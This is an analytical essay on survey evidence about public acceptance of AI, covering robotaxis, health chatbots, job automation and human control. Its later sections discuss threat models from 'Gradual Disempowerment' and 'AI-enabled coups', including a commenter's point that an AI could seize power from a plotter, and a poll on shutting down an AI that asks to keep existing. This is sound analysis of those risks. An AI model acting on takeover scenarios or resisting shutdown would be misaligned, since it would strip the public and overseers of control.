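People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it, but not about everything. The Annenberg center classed respondents as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less often. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

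| Negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic about the country and education, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Familiarity should have reduced all four figures if it simply removed unfounded fears. People who use AI every day may learn that it is a good tutor, but using it gives them no reason to think their employer won't replace them with it. Rutgers similarly found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same share as all adults.

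Many frequent users also don't trust AI to make decisions. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 34 percent of UK adults used AI frequently, but only 18 percent trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Even if everyone who trusted it was a frequent user, nearly half of frequent users did not trust it. In the Johns Hopkins poll, people with the most positive views of AI also supported a legal right to deal with a human. This suggests that enthusiasts want to keep a person available too, although people who like AI don't necessarily use it often.

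Better knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain why daily users are more favorable toward it. When Rutgers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49 percent right, compared with 48 percent for everyone. Yet 82 percent of daily users thought they understood the basics of how AI works.

Young people's views don't fit easily with the idea that familiarity brings acceptance. King's College London found in August 2026 that Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s on, used AI regularly more often than Millennials and Boomers did. They were also more likely to limit their use and thought AI had more risks than benefits. Yet they tended to choose "confident" and "excited" to describe their feelings about AI, while Boomers were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous".

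### How use can rise while acceptance falls

Acceptance of AI need not rise as more people use it, even if users accept it more than non-users do. The next table shows why, using Rutgers's figures for the share of people who use AI and invented figures for acceptance.

| | Before | New users adopt users' views | Nobody changes their mind | Everyone becomes warier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 50% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
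| Users who accept AI decisions | 50% | 50% | 41% | 36% |
| Non-users who accept them | 20% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| All who accept them | 35% | 42% | 35% | 30% |

If half of the population uses AI, and acceptance is 50 percent among users and 20 percent among non-users, total acceptance is 0.50 × 50 + 0.50 × 20 = 35 percent. If use then rises to 72 percent and the new users become as favorable as the old ones, total acceptance rises to 0.72 × 50 + 0.28 × 20 ≈ 42 percent.

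The new users may instead keep the views they had before. Acceptance among users then falls to 41 percent because skeptical people have joined the group, but overall acceptance stays at 35 percent. A poll that reported only the figures for users would wrongly suggest that using AI had made people less accepting.

Total acceptance can fall below 35 percent only if some people become less accepting of AI or the pollster's sample changes. In the last column, acceptance falls among both users and non-users, though users still accept AI more than twice as often as non-users.

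The gap doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) points out that a survey at a single point in time can't show whether use changes attitudes or attitudes lead to use. To find out, researchers need to know what people thought before they started using AI.

### Following the same people

For the Danish study *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024. By then 20 percent had used ChatGPT. The table shows the share in each group who thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

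| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 62% | 56% |
| Had not used it | 35% | 29% |

Future users were already about 26 points more favorable than the other group before they could have tried ChatGPT, and the gap was about the same in the later year. Both groups became about 6 points less favorable between the two years, much as in the last column of the invented example. Among all participants, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 3.3 to 6.7 percent.

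Isaksen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using ChatGPT can improve opinions, based on how views changed among people who were unsure in 2022. Of those who went on to use ChatGPT, 29 percent saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had about three times the odds of making this change rather than remaining unsure. Among people who already saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71 percent of users still did in 2024, compared with 52 percent of non-users.

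These comparisons probably overstate ChatGPT's influence, because a person's answer on a given day depends partly on chance. Someone with a fairly good opinion of technology may tick "don't know" in 2022 when she is in a hurry, then give her usual favorable answer in 2024. There were probably more such people among the future ChatGPT users, since that group was more favorable from the start. They would have tended to return to a favorable answer even if they had never used ChatGPT.

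The participants were also unusual. Their average age was 65, about half had diabetes, and only 13 percent of the ChatGPT users used it often. Younger people who use it daily might react differently.

An experiment avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. The participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

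Those encouraged to use ChatGPT became more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it. They did not become more afraid for their own jobs. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that using ChatGPT improved their attitudes toward AI, at least for a while.

The Danish and British results are compatible, because half an hour with a helpful tool can improve someone's opinion of AI even if two years of news, scams and worries about work have lowered public opinion. Haslberger and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the tasks. They also asked about AI in general, and seeing ChatGPT write a good email teaches a person little about whether it should grant parole.

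*From Creepiness to Delegation*, by Ehrhardt, comes closer to answering that question. It reports a panel survey that asked Americans six times between late 2024 and mid-2025 how useful and how creepy they found their favorite AI, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI systems make decisions. Ehrhardt tests whether a person's trust rises before their willingness to delegate does. Only 434 of the original 1,007 participants remained by the last survey, and people who lost interest in AI may have been the most likely to leave.

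Wheeler and colleagues recommend similar studies for everyday tasks, because their participants judged imagined AI agents rather than real ones they had used. A person might insist on approving every purchase after an agent books the wrong flight, or stop checking after it books twenty good ones.

### Health questions to chatbots

People ask chatbots about their health, yet many don't want their doctor to rely on AI. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that the British public already uses AI for health advice but is anxious and divided about how far it should go. Most Americans in the Pew survey were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks such as diagnosis.

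Stated and revealed preferences need not conflict here. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* reports a survey in which 65 percent agreed that ChatGPT can provide helpful health information to support their decisions. But 81 percent knew that using it for self-diagnosis or advice on medicines could lead to wrong decisions, and 92 percent thought a professional was necessary for an accurate diagnosis and safe medication. At least 46 percent (65 + 81 − 100) must have thought both that ChatGPT can be helpful and that relying on it could lead to wrong decisions.

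People can sensibly use a chatbot for information and still want a doctor to make the diagnosis. When they use a chatbot, they keep the final decision, since they can ignore its answer or ask someone else. A patient whose doctor relies on AI has less control and may not know the doctor is using it.

People also rarely choose between a chatbot and a doctor on equal terms. At two in the morning, a parent with a feverish child may have only a free chatbot to ask. Using it shows that she prefers some advice to none. To learn whether she prefers its advice to a doctor's, researchers would have to offer her both at the same price and speed. The job applicants in the Philippines chose on more equal terms, and most picked the AI interviewer, though a human still made the hiring decision.

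### Robotaxis in cities that have them

Robotaxi passengers hand over far more control than people who ask a chatbot for advice, because the car decides when to brake and whether to pull out, with no driver to review its decisions. Waymo gives more than half a million such rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Many people therefore accept AI-only decisions that could kill them, although most people surveyed about courts, hospitals and employers reject AI-only decisions there.

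San Franciscans became more supportive of autonomous vehicles as the cars became common. Support rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in 2025, and opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF is a local advocacy group, and its title suggests that it welcomes the result. That alone is not enough reason to dismiss such a large change, since the group also published the unfavorable 2023 figures.

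Supporters of autonomous vehicles mostly gave reasons related to performance. When GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) asked 539 supporters to explain their view in their own words, 30 percent said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18 percent mentioned dependable or efficient service. Another 16 percent thought the cars were safer than ride-shares, perhaps because there is no stranger at the wheel. Only 12 percent considered them the way of the future.

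The people who opposed driverless cars in 2023 seem to have objected mostly to the cars' performance. A good driving record should not have won over so many of them if they had mainly objected on principle to a machine making life-and-death decisions on the road. It is less clear whether they changed their minds because they saw the cars every day or because they heard that the cars were safe, since the two happened together. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported by Axios (2026), found that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer crashes than human drivers, but it appeared a year after GrowSF's poll and so can't have influenced it. Support in 2023 may also have been unusually low, because accidents involving the rival company Cruise had recently damaged the technology's reputation.

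In a 2026 survey of more than 3,000 US consumers, people in cities where Waymo operated were more likely to accept autonomous vehicles, while most people in cities without it remained doubtful, according to the car news site InsideEVs. Familiarity may explain the difference, but Waymo also had good reason to start in places where people like new technology.

Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying people before and after robotaxis arrive in their cities, and surveying people in similar cities without robotaxis at the same times. If support rose by 20 points in the new robotaxi cities and by 5 in the others, local exposure would account for about 15 points. Waymo planned to enter 11 new cities in 2026, so researchers have had the opportunity. They would also need to ask why people object, since some critics in San Francisco worry less about the AI's judgment than about empty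 cars adding to traffic, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit.

Acceptance can also fall again if the cars drive badly. Fortune reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a closed construction area. GrowSF conducted its polls before this happened.

Robotaxis may be a poor guide to whether people would get used to AI in courts or parole hearings. A passenger knows by the end of the ride whether the car drove well, and can take an ordinary taxi next time if it didn't. If an AI denies a prisoner parole, he never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble, and he can't choose a different parole board for his next hearing.

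## Do people protect the roles that give the public power over its institutions?

People protect some of these roles but not others. They strongly resist AI judges and lawmakers, whose human counterparts can check a government. But they resist AI clergy and childcare workers at least as strongly, although those jobs carry little direct power. They would let AI take over many ordinary jobs that give workers power when they act together. There is too little evidence to tell whether people protect the roles of police officers and company executives.

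### Human leverage

Human leverage is the influence people have over institutions because those institutions need their work, consent or cooperation. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, even if its leaders care little about them. A general whose soldiers might desert has a reason not to order them to fire on their neighbors.

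Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this leverage without any AI rebelling. They say people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with human interests both by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and by being necessary to them. In the United States, labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the influence that comes from being necessary because nobody has seen a society without it.

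For the state, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does more of the work, so more tax revenue comes from AI profits and less from wages.
2. The government depends less on its citizens' skills and has less to lose by ignoring them.
3. AI takes over much of policing, surveillance and combat. The government then needs fewer people who might refuse orders, and it can stop protests before they grow.
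4. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to suggest laws, write them and explain what they mean. Voters find it harder to understand decisions or change them.

People might accept each step partly because it could bring benefits, such as less crime and corruption. Competition also adds pressure, since a company or army that keeps humans in every role may lose to one that doesn't.

The best existing evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their governments need little tax from citizens and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, can act more independently of them. Norway, a democracy with large oil revenues, is a counterexample, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. It may show only that institutions built while a state needed its people can outlast that need for some time.

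Critics can also reply that rights don't depend on usefulness, since pensioners vote and receive healthcare although most no longer work. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their rights as soon as they lost their jobs. It is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed, because today's pensioners have working children who would object if their parents were mistreated, and the officials and soldiers who would have to mistreat them expect to grow old themselves.

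*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. If the loss is slow, voters might notice it and limit automation while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because losses of power in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for their living on a government that no longer depended on them.

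The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether laws and elections can protect people who have lost their economic importance. Surveys can't settle that, but they can show whether people want humans to keep the jobs that matter most if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

### Refusing an order

Governments need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar emphasize this point in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a democracy needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do that work, the leader would no longer have to persuade the soldiers and officials.

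If an illegal plan needs 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Real officials influence each other and may all fear the same police chief, so a large group is a less reliable safeguard than the first figure suggests. But a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the opportunity to stop it.

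Soldiers have taken part in massacres, and human armies have carried out every military coup so far, so there is reason not to rely too much on soldiers refusing orders. An army of machines that obeyed only lawful orders might be safer than one whose officers can turn against an elected government.

Developers could try to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but whoever trains them decides which orders they treat as unlawful, and might change the rule later. Human soldiers also differ, so some may resist an order that most obey, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse.

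A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seized power with AI could then lose that power to the AI, because he would have to trust it and would have few humans to help control it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but the public would be little better off if the AI took power instead.

### Comparing power with public protection

Three tests give a rough idea of how much a job contributes to the public's power:

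1. Can the person who holds it refuse an order that matters to those in power?
2. Does that person control force or money?
3. Can that person help remove those in power?

A nurse and a general each have one vote, so the tests are about what the job adds to that. The answers in the table are judgments about a typical democracy. The last column summarizes the surveys and experiments on each role, and any score in it is the average on Friis and Riley's seven-point scale of moral repugnance.

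| Role | Refuse an order | Control force or money | Remove those in power | Public protection against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Yes | No, others enforce their rulings | Rarely, for example in a disputed election | Strong (5.62 for administrative law judges) |
| Soldiers | Yes | Force | Yes, by a coup or by not defending the government | Strong, but much weaker if AI endangers fewer civilians |
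| Police | Yes | Force | Sometimes, by not defending the government | No data on replacing officers |
| Legislators | Yes, by voting against it | Money | Yes, for example by impeachment | Strong |
| Government officials | Yes | Some money | Rarely, though some run elections | Weak for routine paperwork, stronger for decisions about people |
| Company executives | Sometimes, if the law allows | Money | No | No data on replacing executives |
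| Ordinary workers | Together, by striking | Together, through the work and taxes they provide | Together, for example by a general strike | Weak for many occupations |
| Doctors | Yes, for example an order to assist in torture | No | No | Strong against AI alone, weak against AI that assists |
| Carers | Rarely one that matters to a government | No | No | Strong (5.86 for childcare workers) |
| Clergy | Sometimes, for example an order to endorse the government | No | Not directly, though some have led protest movements | Strong (5.91) |

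The table shows who could use power, assuming a human really does the job. A human who only signs off on an AI's decisions may hold no power.

The clearest examples are judges and legislators, who can block a government's plans. People want both roles kept human even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately. But the score for judges is for administrative law judges, who mostly settle disputes between individuals and government agencies, for example over a disability benefit. They can rule against an agency, but they don't usually decide whether a president has broken the law. People would presumably protect a constitutional court at least as strongly, but the score doesn't measure this.

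Soldiers have more power than anyone else in the table, since they can refuse to attack their fellow citizens and can overthrow a government. The public protects their role only conditionally, since most participants in the American drone experiment chose the autonomous drone if it endangered fewer civilians. Soldiers' role as a check on government depends on who commands the drone and whether anyone could refuse to launch it, but the experiment's story was about foreign insurgents, so participants had little reason to think about either.

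The evidence on officials is mixed. People readily accept AI for simple paperwork. A study by Arnesen and colleagues, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that people viewed AI more favorably in refugee settlement and job programs for welfare recipients than in parole. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, participants rated AI that determines eligibility for government benefits only slightly below the midpoint for acceptability. People may therefore accept AI for the original decision on a benefit but want a human judge for the appeal. If so, they would be protecting the role that can overrule the government but giving up many officials who could refuse to carry out its policies.

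The surveys provide much less evidence about police officers and executives. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists ten of Friis and Riley's scores, but none for either role. The study drew its occupations from a US government database that includes police officers and chief executives, so it probably has scores for both. The closest evidence on investigators comes from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, which describes fraud examiners as a job that AI can do but that people don't want it to do. Fraud examiners are an imperfect comparison for police, though, because they rarely carry guns. People in Britain thought the benefits of police face recognition outweighed their concerns, but a police force can use that software without employing fewer officers.

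The closest evidence on whether people want executives to be human is that very few want AI to make final hiring decisions. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic offers better evidence on an executive's power to refuse a government. About half of the respondents in the Change Research and ITIF polls sided with the company or would let AI companies set limits on government use. Many people apparently value a company's ability to refuse, at least when they dislike what the government wants. Neither poll included a question about whether respondents would mind if an AI ran the company.

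Doctors have little power over institutions, apart from refusing to take part in abuses, and people protect their final say on a diagnosis anyway. This suggests that people protect roles for other reasons, and that some of those roles happen to give the public power. The surveys can't rule out that power matters too, because researchers have hardly asked about it. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements:

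- Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

A respondent could agree with all three whether they feared that a dictator would turn such weapons on his own people or had never thought about it.

The five beliefs that Eriksson and colleagues used to predict acceptability don't include loss of power either. "It reduces accountability" comes closest, but people can tick it without thinking about the public's power. A vignette experiment could test more directly whether people object to losing that power. Two groups would read about the same proposal for an AI police force, but only one would learn that human officers had recently refused an order to break up a peaceful protest. If that group objected more, the officers' ability to refuse would be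 part of the reason.

### Do carers, teachers and clergy have another kind of power?

Some people might reply that the three tests define power too narrowly. A soldier's ability to refuse an order matters only if he thinks the order is wrong, and he learned what is wrong from parents, teachers and perhaps a priest. On this view, people who want to keep childcare and religion human are also protecting the public's power over its institutions, because those roles teach people the morals that later lead them to refuse.

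Kulveit and colleagues give this reply some support, because culture is one of the three systems they discuss. They compare ideas to organisms that need human hosts. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited the harm such ideas can do. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might survive without human believers. They also expect AI to offer companionship, therapy and teaching on a scale humans can't match, because AI doesn't run out of patience. People could then have less influence over the values their society passes on, even while getting more support than ever.

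The public seems to share some of this concern. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the poll *AI Principles* (2026). In it, 73 percent of 1,004 likely voters in the United States sided with a statement that AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, while 15 percent preferred a statement that AI should be allowed to become a tutor, coach or companion if users want it. The first statement also called for extra protection for children and clear labels on AI, so some voters may have chosen it for those reasons.

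In most of the countries that Dong and colleagues surveyed, people had little fear of AI journalists compared with AI in other jobs, though they may worry more about AI news now. If people mainly wanted to protect the jobs that shape values, they should also want to protect journalism, because journalists influence what millions of adults believe about their government. Care and closeness explain the pattern better than influence over values does. Childcare workers and priests have personal relationships with the people they serve, whereas few readers ever meet a journalist.

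The influence of carers and teachers is also too slow to replace the other kinds of power. A child who learns at five to question authority may refuse an unlawful order at 25, but only if armies still employ humans by then. If people kept humans in childcare but not in the army, the children they raised would have few opportunities to use the good judgment they had learned.

### Jobs that nobody defends one by one

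Ordinary workers have little power individually. A cashier who refuses to work loses her job, and the shop opens anyway. But if most of a country's cashiers, drivers and warehouse workers strike, the government has to respond. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these workers' taxes and skills also give a government reasons to look after them. This leverage is spread over hundreds of occupations, most of which inspire little moral concern.

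Survey researchers ask about these occupations one at a time. Friis and Riley did so and found majority support for automating more than half of them with a better and cheaper AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives cashiers and conveyor operators as examples of jobs that people would already hand over, although AI can't yet do them fully. A respondent who agrees to automate cashiers, then file clerks, then switchboard operators has not agreed to automate more than half of all occupations together, and she might well object if told the total. Friis and Riley also didn't ask people about their own jobs. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), Riley acknowledges that people may become less comfortable once automation happens and they have more at stake.

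For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about tasks they knew from their own jobs. The main question was how much, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job.

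For 46 percent of the 844 tasks, the average answer was above 3. Only 7 percent of the tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a task at least a 3, their most common reason, in 69 percent of cases, was that automating it would free up time for more valuable work. People in arts, design and media were much more reluctant. Only 17 percent of their tasks averaged above 3, and several of these workers wanted AI to organize their work but not to create anything.

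Workers tended to want less automation for tasks they enjoyed and for tasks whose automation might put them out of work, but both relationships were weak (correlations of −0.28 and −0.22). When they spoke about how they imagined using AI, 28 percent expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of those, 23 percent feared that AI would replace them, and 45 percent didn't trust it to do the work well. So about 6 percent of all participants (0.28 × 0.23) said they feared being replaced. More may have had this fear without mentioning it, because the question was about how they would use AI, and some may have worried that employers would see their answers.

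Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between the worker and the AI each task would need, from 1 (the AI works alone) to 5 (the AI needs a human throughout). In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose the highest level.

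A preference for partnership with AI doesn't protect people's leverage by itself, because an equal partnership may need far fewer people. Suppose a tax office has 200 clerks who each spend 40 percent of the day copying figures, and all of them are glad to let AI do it. The remaining work takes only 120 clerks. If the office lets the other 80 go, a strike by everyone left will affect less of its work than a full strike would have before, and the AI may be able to cover for them. The clerks only wanted to get rid of a dull task, and no single clerk could have preserved their collective leverage by continuing to copy figures.

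The study covers only tasks done on a computer, so it provides little evidence about soldiers, police officers or most carers. Participants came from LinkedIn and two freelancing and survey websites. Each task received only about eight ratings on average, so the overall share of tasks that people would hand over is more reliable than the figure for any one task. That share shows that workers don't generally defend their work as a source of power, although nobody asked them to think of it that way.

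Unions could defend the public's power over its institutions, because a union represents many workers at once and can bargain over how many people an employer keeps. The surveys measure opinions one person and one job at a time, so they could miss support for this kind of protection.

### Whom people expect to gain power

Americans worry about who will gain power from AI, though this rarely appears among their reasons for protecting particular jobs. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power by encouraging AI's use, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Yet 71 percent also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49 percent (78 + 71 − 100) believed they wanted both power and scientific progress. The question was about the companies' aims, and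 some respondents may expect them to fail.

Voters have also become more worried about technology companies relative to the government. In 2019, 58 percent were more concerned about the government and 35 percent about technology companies, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. By 2026, the share more concerned about technology companies was larger by about 5 points. AI is probably not the only cause, because people also blame these companies for social media and the loss of privacy.

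Many Americans feel they have little power to lose. In YouGov's *Power of Groups* (2026), a survey of 2,170 adult citizens, 9 percent thought people like them had a lot of power in the United States, 23 percent thought they had some, and the largest group, 41 percent, answered "not much". People who don't feel that their work or cooperation gives them influence have no reason to mention it when a pollster asks about AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of this leverage works without anyone using it deliberately, so people could have more of it than they realize.

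Large majorities support human control of AI when pollsters ask about it in general terms. In *AI Principles*, 77 percent of likely voters agreed more with a statement that AI must stay under human control, while 11 percent preferred one that AI should run with more independence. When asked about single principles, 83 percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the same share agreed that human operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. An earlier Sentience Institute survey, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found that 85 percent of Americans thought AI should remain subservient to humans, although 71 percent thought sentient AI would deserve respect. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' own study generally accepted shutting down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing.

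The wording partly explains these large majorities. The statement in favor of human control also included a demand for honesty from developers, while the alternative described "mandatory human oversight" as an obstacle to progress. Voters could only choose one whole statement or answer "not sure". People also agree more easily with a principle when they don't have to give anything up for it, and those who want humanity to stay in control may still prefer a cheaper AI accountant.

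"Human control" also leaves open which humans have it. A single executive who could reliably switch off an AI would satisfy the demand for human control, even if nobody else had any influence over it. Another question in the same poll was more directly about the public's power. Sixty-nine percent sided with a statement that AI must not concentrate control in a few hands and that the public should guide the big decisions about its role, while sixteen percent preferred a statement that the most advanced AI will inevitably concentrate in a few companies and that policy should not punish size.
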